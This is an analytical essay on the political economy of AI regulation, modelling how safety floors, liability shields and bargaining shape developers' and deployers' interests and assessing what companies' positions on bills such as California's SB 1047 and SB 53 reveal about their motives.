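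That explanation works only for a company that wants duties on its customers as well as itself. In this model, a developer never gains from a minimum safety investment that binds only itself, because it could have invested that much without a law. American frontier laws bind developers and mostly impose no duties on their customers. A developer that supports one of these laws must therefore be gaining something the model leaves out, or be willing to pay for the extra safety. It wouldn't need a law to make its promise to invest binding if it could write that promise into its contracts with specialists.

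The specialist and the developer each do best when the rule binds only the other and worst when it binds only themselves. The specialist gets 2 when the rule binds only the developer, 1.875 when there are floors on both, 1.5 with no rule and 0.095 when the rule binds only the specialist. The developer gets 1.375, 1.875, 1.5 and 1.9 in the same four cases. So an association of software firms that asks legislators to regulate "the models, not the users" may be just as self-interested as a developer that asks them to regulate users instead.

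Specialists may also be worse at the job. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt models for the settings where harm occurs. In the example, if the specialist's costs doubled and the developer did nothing, the specialist would quit at any floor above 1, instead of any floor above 2. The developer would then have to help its customers meet most rules on uses.

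The EU's AI Act is probably the closest existing law to setting minimum requirements for both model developers and uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Act's separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that build systems on them, and deployers. Model providers usually have more expertise, but they can't foresee every risk that arises once someone connects a model to particular tools. Other risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to fix once in the model than separately in every product.

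### What changes when the firms can renegotiate

A specialist left with 0.095 would want a better deal. In Laufer and colleagues' full model, the firms bargain over the revenue share after the regulator announces the rule and before either firm invests. One standard prediction, the Nash bargaining solution, is that they choose the share that maximizes the product of their payoffs.

With a floor of 1.9 on the specialist, the developer still invests nothing. The firms divide 2 × 1.9 − ½ × 1.9² = 1.995, and each gets about 1. The developer's share of revenue falls from 50% to about 26%. The product is still less safe than with no rule, but now the developer loses as well.

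| Rule | Safety with a fixed share | Payoffs with a fixed share (developer, specialist) | Payoffs after Nash bargaining (developer, specialist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Floor of 1.9 on the specialist | 1.9 | 1.9, 0.095 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Floor of 1.5 on the developer | 2.5 | 1.375, 2 | 1.31, 2.10 |
| Floors of 1.5 and 3 | 3 | 1.875, 1.875 | 1.875, 1.875 |

Other ways of bargaining give very different results. If the firms choose the share that maximizes their total payoff, the developer gets about 2.90 and the specialist gets nothing. A specialist would probably not sign that contract unless the developer paid it something in advance.

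Floors on both firms therefore still produce a gain under Nash bargaining, but the developer no longer gains from a rule on uses alone. A start-up that pays a developer's list price can do little to change its share, but a large bank can negotiate. We should expect a developer with thousands of small customers to be less concerned about rules on uses than one that depends on a few big contracts.

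Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) replies directly to the backfiring result. His model has one developer and several competing specialists, each of which negotiates its fee with the developer. The specialists may do less safety work when a rule makes the developer do more, but a minimum safety requirement never makes the final product less safe. Strict minimums for either the developer or the specialists reduce profits, and very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market or make the specialists stop using AI.

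Tsoy attributes the difference partly to the earlier model's lack of a direct account of bargaining. That seems a little unfair, since Laufer and colleagues do have the firms bargain over revenue. The timing of the bargaining may matter more. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests before it negotiates, so it can charge a higher fee for a safer AI model that saves its customers work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on revenue shares before the developer invests, so the developer loses nothing by leaving the safety work to the specialist. Whether a developer should want rules on uses depends largely on whether it negotiates its contracts before or after investing.

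Tsoy also finds that the developer may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. The specialists would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but separate fee negotiations don't produce that payment. He suggests that a government could subsidise the developer's safety work and recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. A developer in his model would have good reason to ask for this subsidy instead of either kind of rule. He limits his results to everyday errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, and leaves out catastrophes.

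Some rules on uses affect how a developer's customers compete, rather than setting a minimum safety standard. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models a developer that charges two competing specialist firms for fine-tuning (further training on their own data) and for running the resulting models. In this model, policies that make the firms compete harder on quality, such as a ban on exaggerated claims about AI products, always raise the developer's profit and reduce the firms' profits. Policies that make them compete harder on price can reduce the developer's profit and raise the firms' profits. A developer could therefore sincerely support honest advertising by its customers and also make money from it.

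### What the model leaves out

Laufer and colleagues model only one developer. If there were several, a specialist could leave a developer that had stopped investing in safety, so a rule on uses would benefit developers less. With no rivals in the model, a developer also can't gain by raising rivals' costs or keeping newcomers out. Those motives could easily outweigh everything in the table above.

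In the example, the developer and the specialist are also separate companies. OpenAI sells its models to other firms, but it also runs ChatGPT, so a rule on consumer chatbots binds it directly. With the example's numbers, a single company that did both jobs would choose a safety of 4 without any rule and earn 2 × 4 − ½ × 2² − ½ × 2² = 4. It would have no customer to push the work onto and would not need a law to make promises credible. A floor below 4 would not affect it, and a higher one would only cost it money.

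The model also assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety. That seems reasonable for a legal assistant that invents fewer cases, but less so for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. In a version where the firms invest in both performance and safety, rules can still backfire or benefit both firms, but that version also assumes that revenue rises with safety.

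Liability is also missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accidents to companies in the AI supply chain. If several companies could each reduce a harm, a rule that exposes only some to lawsuits encourages the others to invest too little in preventing it. This resembles backfiring, except that the pressure comes from courts instead of a safety floor. A developer gains if its customers are liable for harm that a better model would have prevented.

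The model also leaves out politics. The regulator announces a floor and the firms respond, but no firm lobbies for a lower floor or accepts a mild law to prevent a harsher one. This omission matters most for frontier rules, because in the model a developer has no reason to support one on its own.

### When a developer prefers frontier rules

A frontier rule adds no burden for a developer if it requires only what the developer already does, which in the example is a floor of 1. A floor of 2 would leave the developer with 3 − ½ × 2² = 1, which is 0.5 less than it would have with a floor of 1. A law that set the floor at 1 and prevented a floor of 2 would therefore be worth 0.5 to the developer.

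A frontier rule can also replace liability. Illinois's SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", according to PPC Land. Quartz (2026) reports that these include events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, property losses of $1 billion or more, and the use of AI to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The shield would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The bill would cover models trained with more than $100 million of computing.

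Suppose a developer faces a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $20 billion judgment for a disaster it didn't cause recklessly. The shield would be worth an average of $20 million a year to the developer. If the reports cost $1 million to write, the developer would be $19 million better off, even if no competitor suffered and the reports made nobody safer.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked on liability bills in other states, told Fortune (2026) that the requirement was very weak and that developers would get "near total protection from liability" in return. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish safety and child protection plans and set up an incident reporting system. The bill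 would also make developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

So two closed frontier developers supported bills that treated liability in opposite ways, and we could not have predicted both positions from the type of company alone. Their products may explain part of the difference. OpenAI has far more consumer users than Anthropic, so liability for harm to children would probably cost it more. Supporting that liability could therefore cost Anthropic little, or even be profitable if it raised a rival's costs. Anthropic may also have thought that developers should pay for such harm.

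Replacing rules on uses would benefit some developers more than others. A developer whose customers bear the cost of compliance might prefer to keep those rules, while one that runs its own chatbot, or has to give large customers a discount when their compliance costs rise, would want them removed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would keep most rules on uses, so it offers little to a developer that wants them removed.

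Much of the industry does not generally favour frontier rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, points out that large parts of the industry fought California's SB 1047 even though it covered only the biggest companies and a narrow class of models. SB 1047 imposed liability and duties before training, so it was not a light burden and did not protect developers. Their resistance therefore fits the prediction.

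### Standards that developers help write

A developer might also prefer frontier rules because it knows more than legislators about how to test a model, and so has more influence over what the rules require. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety and privacy technologies to limit regulation. They use the law professor Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding an existing law and changing what the law will be.

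Their examples of avoidance mostly concern data. In 2021, Google commented on a draft of the EU's AI Act that would have required some developers to meet standards for their datasets and give officials direct access to them. Google said that privacy-enhancing technologies would make this difficult. Some of these techniques train a model on data that stays on users' devices. This can protect users' privacy, but it can also make the company harder to inspect because it never holds a dataset it could show anyone.

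The argument about changing the law is more relevant to frontier rules. Leading developers have published frameworks in which they promise certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. During the debate on SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the newness of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies treat the tests as rigorous enough for voluntary promises but too immature for binding law, then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable.

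An innocent explanation is that a test could be reliable enough to justify delaying a release but too unreliable to justify a court fining the developer. A developer that sincerely believed this would say what Amodei said.

A developer that objects only to writing immature tests into law should have little trouble with compulsory publication, incident reports or access for outside testers, while one that wants regulation to remain voluntary should resist all three. Anthropic's support for SB 3261 counts against the idea that it wanted only voluntary promises. But a developer still writes much of the standard if the law requires it to publish a plan and lets it decide what the plan contains. Support for an independent body with the power to reject the plan would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

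Yew and Judge also describe requests to exempt open-source models. Google asked for such an exemption in the AI Act, and the final law contained one. This doesn't show that Google's request caused it, since many others wanted the same thing. The exemption, which Yew and Judge quote, doesn't apply to systems sold or used as high-risk AI, so open developers are relieved of some duties but remain subject to the Act's main rules on uses.

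Their case is weakest on alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend. They suggest that when developers use AI to train and check other AI, regulators may think human oversight is unnecessary. Their main evidence that this is already happening is that the European Parliament's archive unit wrote that Anthropic's training method "ensures" a model follows its rules. That wording doesn't show that any law has been weakened.

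Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups in comments on federal AI policy, after adjusting for comment length. This counts against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical material in public comments, but Yew and Judge are mainly concerned with research funding and voluntary standards.

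Yew and Judge's argument is best used as a reason to check whether a company offers a safety measure in addition to a legal duty or in place of one. They don't claim that these technologies fail to protect people, or that companies always misdescribe them. A developer that publishes its test results and supports a law requiring publication is offering the results in addition to a duty. If it instead cites them as a reason for having no law, it is asking for an exchange, and legislators should compare what they would get with what they would give up.

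### What each type of company should want

Exemptions matter most to open-weight developers. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how open a developer would make its model if the law exempted models above a certain level of openness. Suppose compliance costs $4 million. A developer with a weak model that would lose $2 million in revenue by opening it enough to qualify for the exemption is better off doing so, while one with a leading model that would lose $10 million is better off staying closed and complying. Developers are therefore likely to argue about the legal definition of "open" as well as the duties the law imposes, and those that release weights but not training data are likely to want a lenient definition.

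The predictions below follow from this model and from the earlier ones about competitors. They assume that each company knows its interest and cares about nothing else. A single position against a company's interest may be a mistake or a favour to an ally, but repeatedly taking positions that cost it money is much better evidence that something else is influencing it, such as its leaders' beliefs or pressure from its staff.

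| Type of company | Should favour | Should resist | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier developer selling mainly to small firms at list prices | Rules on uses; liability for its customers | Strict duties or liability that fall on developers alone | It fights a rule that binds only its customers and wouldn't reduce its sales |
| Closed frontier developer with a large consumer chatbot | Light frontier rules that displace liability or rules on chatbots | Rules on consumer chatbots; liability that grows with use | It backs chatbot rules or liability that would cost it more than its rivals |
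| Open-weight developer | Rules on uses; frontier rules with a broad exemption for open models | Duties to monitor or withdraw released models; liability for altered copies | It accepts a duty to control released models, or opposes an exemption it would qualify for |
| Developer just above a threshold | Higher thresholds; duties that grow with revenue | Fixed yearly costs, such as audits | It asks for a lower threshold that would still cover it, when no close rival would fall under the new one |
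| Firm building products on others' models | Duties and liability for developers | Rules on uses that bind it alone | It campaigns against a frontier rule that wouldn't raise the price it pays or limit the models it can use |
| Supplier of chips or computing power | Rules on uses that leave total demand for computing alone | Limits on training or on chip sales | It supports a limit on training that would reduce its own sales |
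| Venture investor with many young AI companies | Frontier rules with high thresholds that stay high | Rules on uses that bind its companies; duties on open models they rely on | It fights a frontier rule that would exempt its companies even if they succeeded |
| Company in several of these businesses, such as Google | Whatever helps its most profitable AI business, after losses elsewhere | Whatever hurts that business most | It repeatedly sacrifices a large business to protect a small one |

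## What a public position reveals when intentions are hidden

The predictions in the table above are about what companies should want, but outsiders see only what companies say and do. A developer that wants safer AI may say much the same as one that wants fewer competitors. A position is evidence for a motive only if a company with that motive is more likely to take it than a company with another motive that could explain it.

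### An endorsement in numbers

Suppose a developer either seeks protection from rivals or wants AI to be safer, and we think the two equally likely. It then endorses a frontier bill. Say that a developer seeking protection would do this with probability 0.6, because not every frontier bill would protect it, and that a developer wanting safety would do it with probability 0.8. The chance that it seeks protection is now

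0.6 / (0.6 + 0.8) = 43%

So the endorsement has barely changed our minds. Suppose we had learned instead that the developer opposed an exemption for small firms. The probability that it would do so is 0.5 if it seeks protection, since the exemption would free its competitors from the rules, and 0.1 if it wants safety, since small firms rarely train dangerous models. The chance that it seeks protection rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 83%.

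| What the developer does | Probability if it seeks protection | Probability if it wants safety | Chance that it seeks protection, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that advanced AI is dangerous | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Endorses the bill | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Opposes the exemption | 0.5 | 0.1 | 83% |
| Endorses the bill and opposes the exemption | 0.3 | 0.08 | 79% |

In the first row, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so observing it doesn't help distinguish them. This is called observational equivalence. The last row multiplies the probabilities of the two acts, which is valid only if, for a developer with a given motive, one act doesn't make the other more likely. Ten speeches that repeat one position don't meet this condition, so they should count as roughly one piece of evidence.

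These probabilities are invented. Better ones would have to come from past cases in which archives later revealed what a company had wanted. People can also reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree, because they start with different estimates of what the developer wants. After learning that the developer opposed the exemption, a critic who had been 90% sure that it sought protection would be 98% sure, while a sympathiser who had put the chance at 10% would put it at 36%.

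The 83% figure is also correct only if no other motive is possible. A developer that wants a law to slow down everyone in a race would object to exempting any firm close to the frontier. If such a developer would oppose this exemption with probability 0.4, and all three motives start out equally likely, then a developer's opposition raises the probability that it is seeking protection only from 33% to 50%. The strength of an accusation of self-interest therefore depends on how thoroughly the accuser has looked for other explanations. Real companies also have several motives at once, so it may be more sensible to ask which of them would have been enough by itself to produce the position.

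### Sincere and strategic support

Political scientists have studied a similar problem for decades. American employers often endorsed social programmes shortly before Congress passed them. In *Business Power and Social Policy*, Hacker and Pierson (2002) argue that such an endorsement may be either a genuine preference or "reluctant acquiescence" by a group in a weak position. They call the difficulty of telling these apart the problem of preferences. They were replying to some scholars who had concluded that business wanted these programmes all along.

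Suppose a developer prefers no law to a disclosure law, a disclosure law to yearly audits, and yearly audits to licensing. If only audits and licensing could pass, it will endorse audits. When audits pass, it will seem to have got its way, although audits were its third choice out of four. Hacker and Pierson argue that the most important influence is often over which options get serious consideration. A developer could lose every vote on the details of an audit bill and still have won by keeping licensing off the agenda.

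A company's later support for a law does not show that it wanted the law when it was proposed. Employers have sometimes accepted a law because they had no hope of repealing it, or because they had reorganised their business around it. If a developer praises SB 53 in 2027, that will be poor evidence of what it wanted in 2025.

*The "Problem of Preferences"* (Broockman, 2012) examines Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans that became law in 1965. In September 1964 the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) was urging its members to fight any version of it. In November the Democrats won a landslide. Later that month, NAM told a meeting of business leaders that only two members of the key House committee were certain to oppose Medicare. NAM then backed a narrower, voluntary plan from a Republican congressman, John Byrnes. In February 1965 a NAM benefits supervisor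 wrote to Byrnes that industry could strongly support five features of his plan.

Read alone, the letter looks like business support for Medicare. Broockman points out that all five features are improvements on the Johnson administration's plan, and that the letter doesn't compare Byrnes's plan with having no programme. He likens it to a patient asking a dentist for a less painful root canal, which doesn't mean the patient wants one. Medicare's chance of passing had changed between September and February, without any sudden change in the economy. Every theory predicted that business groups would sound friendlier after the election, so only their earlier statements could distinguish between the theories.

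The tactic backfired when Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, combined the administration's bill with Byrnes's plan and a third proposal from the American Medical Association. Congress passed a far larger programme than the one these groups had tried to stop. A developer that offers a mild alternative to a harsh AI bill similarly risks having both become law.

Broockman lists other reasons for taking an insincere position. Political donors support whichever party holds the majority, to gain access to it. A politician may accept a large programme now to block a larger one later, which may be why Mills expanded Medicare. Someone who likes a bill may also oppose it to win further concessions.

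Swenson (2018), in *Misrepresented Interests*, rejects this reading of Medicare. He argues that business was deeply divided and that many large corporations genuinely supported the programme because they stood to gain from it. One of his sources is a 1964 document from the car workers' union on how much Medicare might save the three big car makers. He also says the letter to Byrnes didn't represent NAM's official position, and that scholars infer too much about companies from what their associations say. Broockman defends his method in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences* (2019), arguing that researchers should look at how stated preferences change when the political situation does.

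Broockman seems right about NAM, because its tone changed so soon after the election. But NAM's change is weak evidence about any particular car maker, just as a trade association's position on an AI bill is weak evidence about any one of its members.

### What a charge of capture has to prove

Knowing a company's motive wouldn't settle whether regulatory capture had occurred. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a stricter version of the earlier test for capture. The accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong. The accuser must also show that the industry intended to move policy away from that interest, and that it acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

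Carpenter and Moss insist that neither a benefit nor a motive is enough to prove regulatory capture. If a son quarrelled bitterly with his father days before the father's murder, the police should talk to the son, but the quarrel wouldn't convict him. Private documents can also fall short. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission could be "of great use to the railroads". Writers have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it only records what one interested observer expected the Commission to do.

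Even the Civil Aeronautics Board, Stigler's example of a regulator that kept new airlines out, doesn't fully meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of regulatory capture. They think it probably comes closest of any American case, but they still find proof of the airlines' intent and action elusive. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls their definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases, but reply that false diagnoses are far more common. Their standard is reasonable for a historian, but a legislator who has to vote next month will have to act on weaker evidence.

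One reason for a high standard is that large companies can benefit from a regulator they have never influenced. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) models an agency that approves products, such as drugs, while learning about them under political pressure. Companies that submit more applications can expect approval to be faster and more likely, even if producers haven't captured the agency. Similarly, an AI auditor might review a large developer's tenth model faster than a newcomer's first, simply because it already knew the large developer's methods. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Carpenter adds that few of the studies that find a match between policy and an industry's wishes have shown that capture explains it, rather than something more innocent.

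Capture can also weaken regulation. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture and discuss preemption as one possible route to it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that certain lenders they supervised didn't have to obey state mortgage laws. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture, because voters can judge the legislators for it. A critic of the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause can cite the banking rulings as a precedent. To call the clause capture, the critic would still have to show that it harms the public and that developers helped bring it about.

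### What the position costs the company

A costly signal is an action that is evidence of a company's preferences because a company without them would find it too expensive. Endorsing a bill is often much cheaper than it looks. Its expected cost is the cost of the law multiplied by how much the endorsement raises the chance of passage. If a law would cost a developer $200 million a year and its endorsement raises the chance of passage by one percentage point, the endorsement has an expected cost of $2 million a year. Goodwill from staff and customers could easily be worth more than that. Supporting a bill that is certain to fail or certain to pass costs almost nothing.

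We also have to subtract the company's gains from what the position costs it. The incumbent in the entry example gained more from its rival's departure than the rule cost it, so its willingness to accept that cost wasn't evidence of public spirit. When a position loses a company money on balance, we can rule out only the motives that wouldn't have justified the loss. Its leaders may fear a catastrophe, or they may have misjudged the market.

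### Which amendments it asks for

A request for an amendment is usually more informative than an endorsement because it shows which clause matters to the company. A developer that asks a legislature to extend costly audits to much smaller firms is acting as it would if it wanted protection from competitors. That motive is a poor explanation if the developer asks for stronger whistleblower protection for its own staff. Timing also matters, because a developer that endorses a bill only after the legislature has removed liability is endorsing the weaker version.

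Companies bargain, however, and may ask for far more than they expect to get. They can also save their most self-serving requests for private meetings, and some of their public requests are only meant to fix bad drafting.

A company's request appearing in the final text does not prove that the company put it there. Such influence is hard to trace even when every comment is public. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

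### When it took the position

If a company is alone in supporting a bill that looks likely to fail, it can't be doing so because it thinks the bill is certain to pass. Once passage is nearly certain, sincere and reluctant supporters look the same. The best evidence comes from comparing one company's statements before and after an event that changed a bill's chances of passing but not what it would cost the company, as the 1964 election did for Medicare.

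The sociologist Walter Korpi proposed a simpler rule, that whoever starts the campaign for a policy probably wants it most. Broockman shows why the rule can fail. In 1960 the American Medical Association and business groups promoted a small, state-run medical programme for poor older people because they hoped it would head off Medicare. An AI company could likewise campaign early and enthusiastically for a modest law to head off a stricter one. To judge whether it had, we would need to know whether a stricter bill was already gaining support when the campaign began, and what the company had said before then.

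A developer's silence is harder to interpret. Hacker and Pierson argue that before the 1930s American states limited social programmes for fear that employers would leave or stop investing, so employers often had little need to lobby. Similarly, a state that hopes to attract a data centre might soften its AI bill before any developer asks.

### Who else takes the same side

If two companies with the same interests take opposite positions, their interests can't fully explain the disagreement, but such pairs are rare. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell access to closed models, but when they supported opposite approaches to liability in Illinois, their different numbers of consumer users could explain why. Agreement is also ambiguous, since companies may share beliefs as well as interests. A company that takes no position may just be letting a rival pay for the lobbying.

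A developer can get credit for endorsing a bill while its trade association works to defeat it. But the developer may simply have lost a vote within the association, and Swenson's warning about associations applies here. What the developer does next is more informative, for instance whether it publicly rejects the association's position or resigns from the association. Investors' positions are weaker evidence of a developer's intentions, because a venture fund with stakes in dozens of companies has interests that no single developer shares. It is harder to find an innocent explanation when a chief executive personally contradicts the company's position.

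The same person may also say different things to different audiences. Broockman found that Mills told older constituents that some form of Medicare was necessary, but almost entirely avoided the subject with local chambers of commerce, even after Medicare passed. We can likewise compare what a developer tells legislators with what it tells shareholders.

### Whether it acts without a law

A company that already does what a bill would require has shown that it can bear the cost, but this is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because the company has less to lose from the bill and may gain if its rivals have to catch up. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied with them. He presumed that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, or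 broad public support for the limits, could explain the same facts.

When a company asks for a law requiring something it doesn't already do, whether this casts doubt on its sincerity depends largely on the measure. A developer in a race can sincerely want a law that slows everyone and still keep racing. But publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers puts a developer at little disadvantage, whatever its rivals do. If it asks for a law requiring these measures and hasn't adopted them itself, the gap is much harder to explain innocently.

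### Do motives matter if the policy is good?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An audit rule that prevents disasters at a modest cost is a good rule even if its main corporate supporter only wants to ruin a competitor. This objection to judging a rule by its supporters' motives is correct when legislators are deciding on a finished text whose effects they understand. The same applies to a bill's opponents, since a company that would lose money from a bill may still be right that it is bad.

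Carpenter and Moss argue that even proven regulatory capture may not justify repealing a rule. Under what they call weak capture, industry influence has reduced the rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. Only under strong capture would the public be better off with no rule or a completely new one.

Legislators seldom understand a bill's effects that well, though. They depend on developers to tell them what a safety test can detect and what an audit would cost, and they should trust the answers less when the developer profits from being believed. They also have to anticipate what the developer will do later, such as lobbying to narrow an exemption once the law has passed. Laws like SB 53 let each developer write its own safety framework, so their effect depends partly on what the developer wants.

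### Can incentives explain any position?

A critic can say that a developer supports a frontier bill to keep out competitors, opposes it to avoid the cost, or stays silent to let its trade association do the unpopular lobbying. An analyst who would accept whichever explanation fits the developer's position hasn't explained why it took that position. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, called this "the lurking danger of tautology". Every regulation moves money from some people to others, so an analyst looking for winners will always find some. Stigler's advice to deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones makes this mistake easy.

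This kind of reasoning violates the rules of probability, because if one outcome is evidence for the accusation, the other must be evidence against it. In the first example, the developer endorses the bill with probability 0.6 if it seeks protection and 0.8 if it wants safety. An endorsement therefore lowers the chance that it seeks protection from 50% to 43%, and a failure to endorse raises it to 67%. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, 70% and 30%, these average to the original 50%.

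Analysts can reduce this problem by writing down their predictions first, along with what would count against them, as the table of company types does. This works less well for old disputes, because anyone who remembers the fight over SB 1047 already knows who opposed it. A fairer test would use a text that companies haven't yet seen. Trahan has released only an outline of her revised FRONTIER Act, so analysts can still write down which kinds of developer they expect to turn against the full bill if it leaves stricter state laws in force.

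Hacker and Pierson also recommend working out interests in advance. Broockman objects that in practice it is nearly impossible to establish what is in a group's interest, and harder still to establish what the group believes is in its interest. His objection is reasonable, since one failed prediction may mean only that the analyst misunderstood the company's business. It is therefore better to make many predictions and compare their accuracy with that of a cruder forecast, such as that every company will oppose every rule that costs it money. If the crude forecast is just as accurate, the theory about rivals, thresholds and customers has not improved the predictions.

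## Positions companies took on actual bills and codes, 2023 to 2026

The crude forecast that every company opposes every rule that costs it money is very accurate for trade associations on the AI measures of 2023 to 2026, but less accurate for the developers themselves. Anthropic endorsed a law that binds it, Elon Musk endorsed a much stricter bill that would have covered his company, and OpenAI came to support compulsory audits.

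This section classifies each company's position as support, support if amended, neutral, oppose or silent. A company counts as supporting a bill if it asks legislators to pass it or a governor to sign it. Praise after the signing doesn't count, because it can no longer affect whether the bill becomes law. A trade association's position counts as the association's own, not its members'.

"Silent" is the hardest classification to justify, because someone must have looked for a public position and found none. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, checked, and its company-by-company table from November 2025 lists "no public stance" for several developers. Microsoft isn't in that table, so the lack of a recorded position for it may only mean that nobody checked.

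### SB 1047

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047. It said that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment, ThePrint reported. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reporting would hinder innovation. Google and Meta sent letters of concern to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, and the institute classifies both as opponents. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

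Musk, who runs xAI, backed the bill in a post on X. The endorsement was personal, but xAI made no contrary statement, so it seems fair to code the company as a supporter.

In a July 2024 letter to an Assembly committee, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood, but promised support if legislators made all of 15 changes. Most of the changes were based on an approach it called deterrence. The bill let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety protocol even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted developers to decide what their protocols contained, and the state to step in before a catastrophe only if one was imminent or if a protocol was missing, ignored or misrepresented. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer with a poor protocol could share liability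 even if somebody else had misused its model.

Some of these requests are hard to explain as an attempt to shut out smaller firms. Anthropic proposed letting a state agency raise the bill's threshold, but did not propose a power to lower it. It also wanted to exempt firms that adapt another company's model from a developer's duties unless they spent at least $10 million or 10% of the original training cost, whichever was greater. A smaller firm could have spent almost $50 million adapting a model that cost $500 million to train and stayed exempt. A company seeking protection from rivals should also prefer fixed costs to liability, but Anthropic offered to accept liability and resisted state-written standards.

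Other requests plainly served Anthropic's interests. It asked legislators to delete a section on uniform pricing for computing power, which it buys, and for AI models, which it sells. It wanted narrower whistleblower protection that excluded contractors' staff. It also wanted to replace deletion of a dangerous model, as a remedy, with "full securing", which would let the developer keep a few well-guarded copies. Anthropic gave a public-spirited reason for each request, arguing, for example, that broad whistleblower rules could lead to leaks of trade secrets. It may also have conceded less than it appeared to when it offered a liability clause, which it described as mostly clarifying existing law.

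The legislature adopted some of the changes. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. The Future of Life Institute describes the letter as cautious support. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the fight comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, counts Anthropic as a supporter. But Anthropic never asked Newsom to sign, so "neutral, leaning towards support" seems a better classification. The letter may still have helped the bill's supporters, since it arrived more than a month before the veto, when the outcome was open.

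Many opponents of SB 1047 called it a plot by big AI companies to capture their regulator. Astral Codex Ten replies that three of the biggest opposed the bill. This is a good reply for SB 1047, but it doesn't carry over to milder bills, which cost incumbents much less.

### The milder successors

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. The law omitted much of what Anthropic had objected to in its requests the previous year.

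| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 a month later | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over a protocol's content before any harm | Mostly granted, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Fines for breaking one's own framework |
| No new Frontier Model Division | Division gone; another agency got some of its powers | No such division |
| No identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks kept | No such checks |
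| 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Short deadline kept | 15 days |
| Liability that depends partly on the quality of the protocol | Granted | No such clause |

SB 53 also lacks the liability clause, which was the main thing Anthropic had offered in return. Anthropic had warned in its August 2024 letter that under such a law, companies could declare very weak safety practices and risk only public disapproval. SB 53 is only a little tougher than that, since it penalises developers that break their promises.

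Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have been sincere. A company that wants a strong law can reasonably accept a weak one, and Anthropic later supported liability for harm to children in Illinois's SB 3261. But a company that was happy to write its own standards would also have endorsed SB 53.

Observers disagree about OpenAI's position on SB 53. The Future of Life Institute lists no public stance, while some others count OpenAI as an opponent. Both base their judgment on the same letter to Newsom, in which OpenAI urged California to align with federal and global frameworks instead of adding its own requirements. OpenAI didn't explicitly ask for the bill's defeat, but a legislature that followed its advice would have passed a quite different bill, so "leaning towards opposition" is the better classification.

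After SB 53 passed, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI was praising the part of the law that might let federal rules take over. Matsui (2025), in a congressional letter against blocking state AI laws, reads too much into this statement by quoting it as evidence that leading AI companies agree with SB 53's approach. Meta also called the law a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it.

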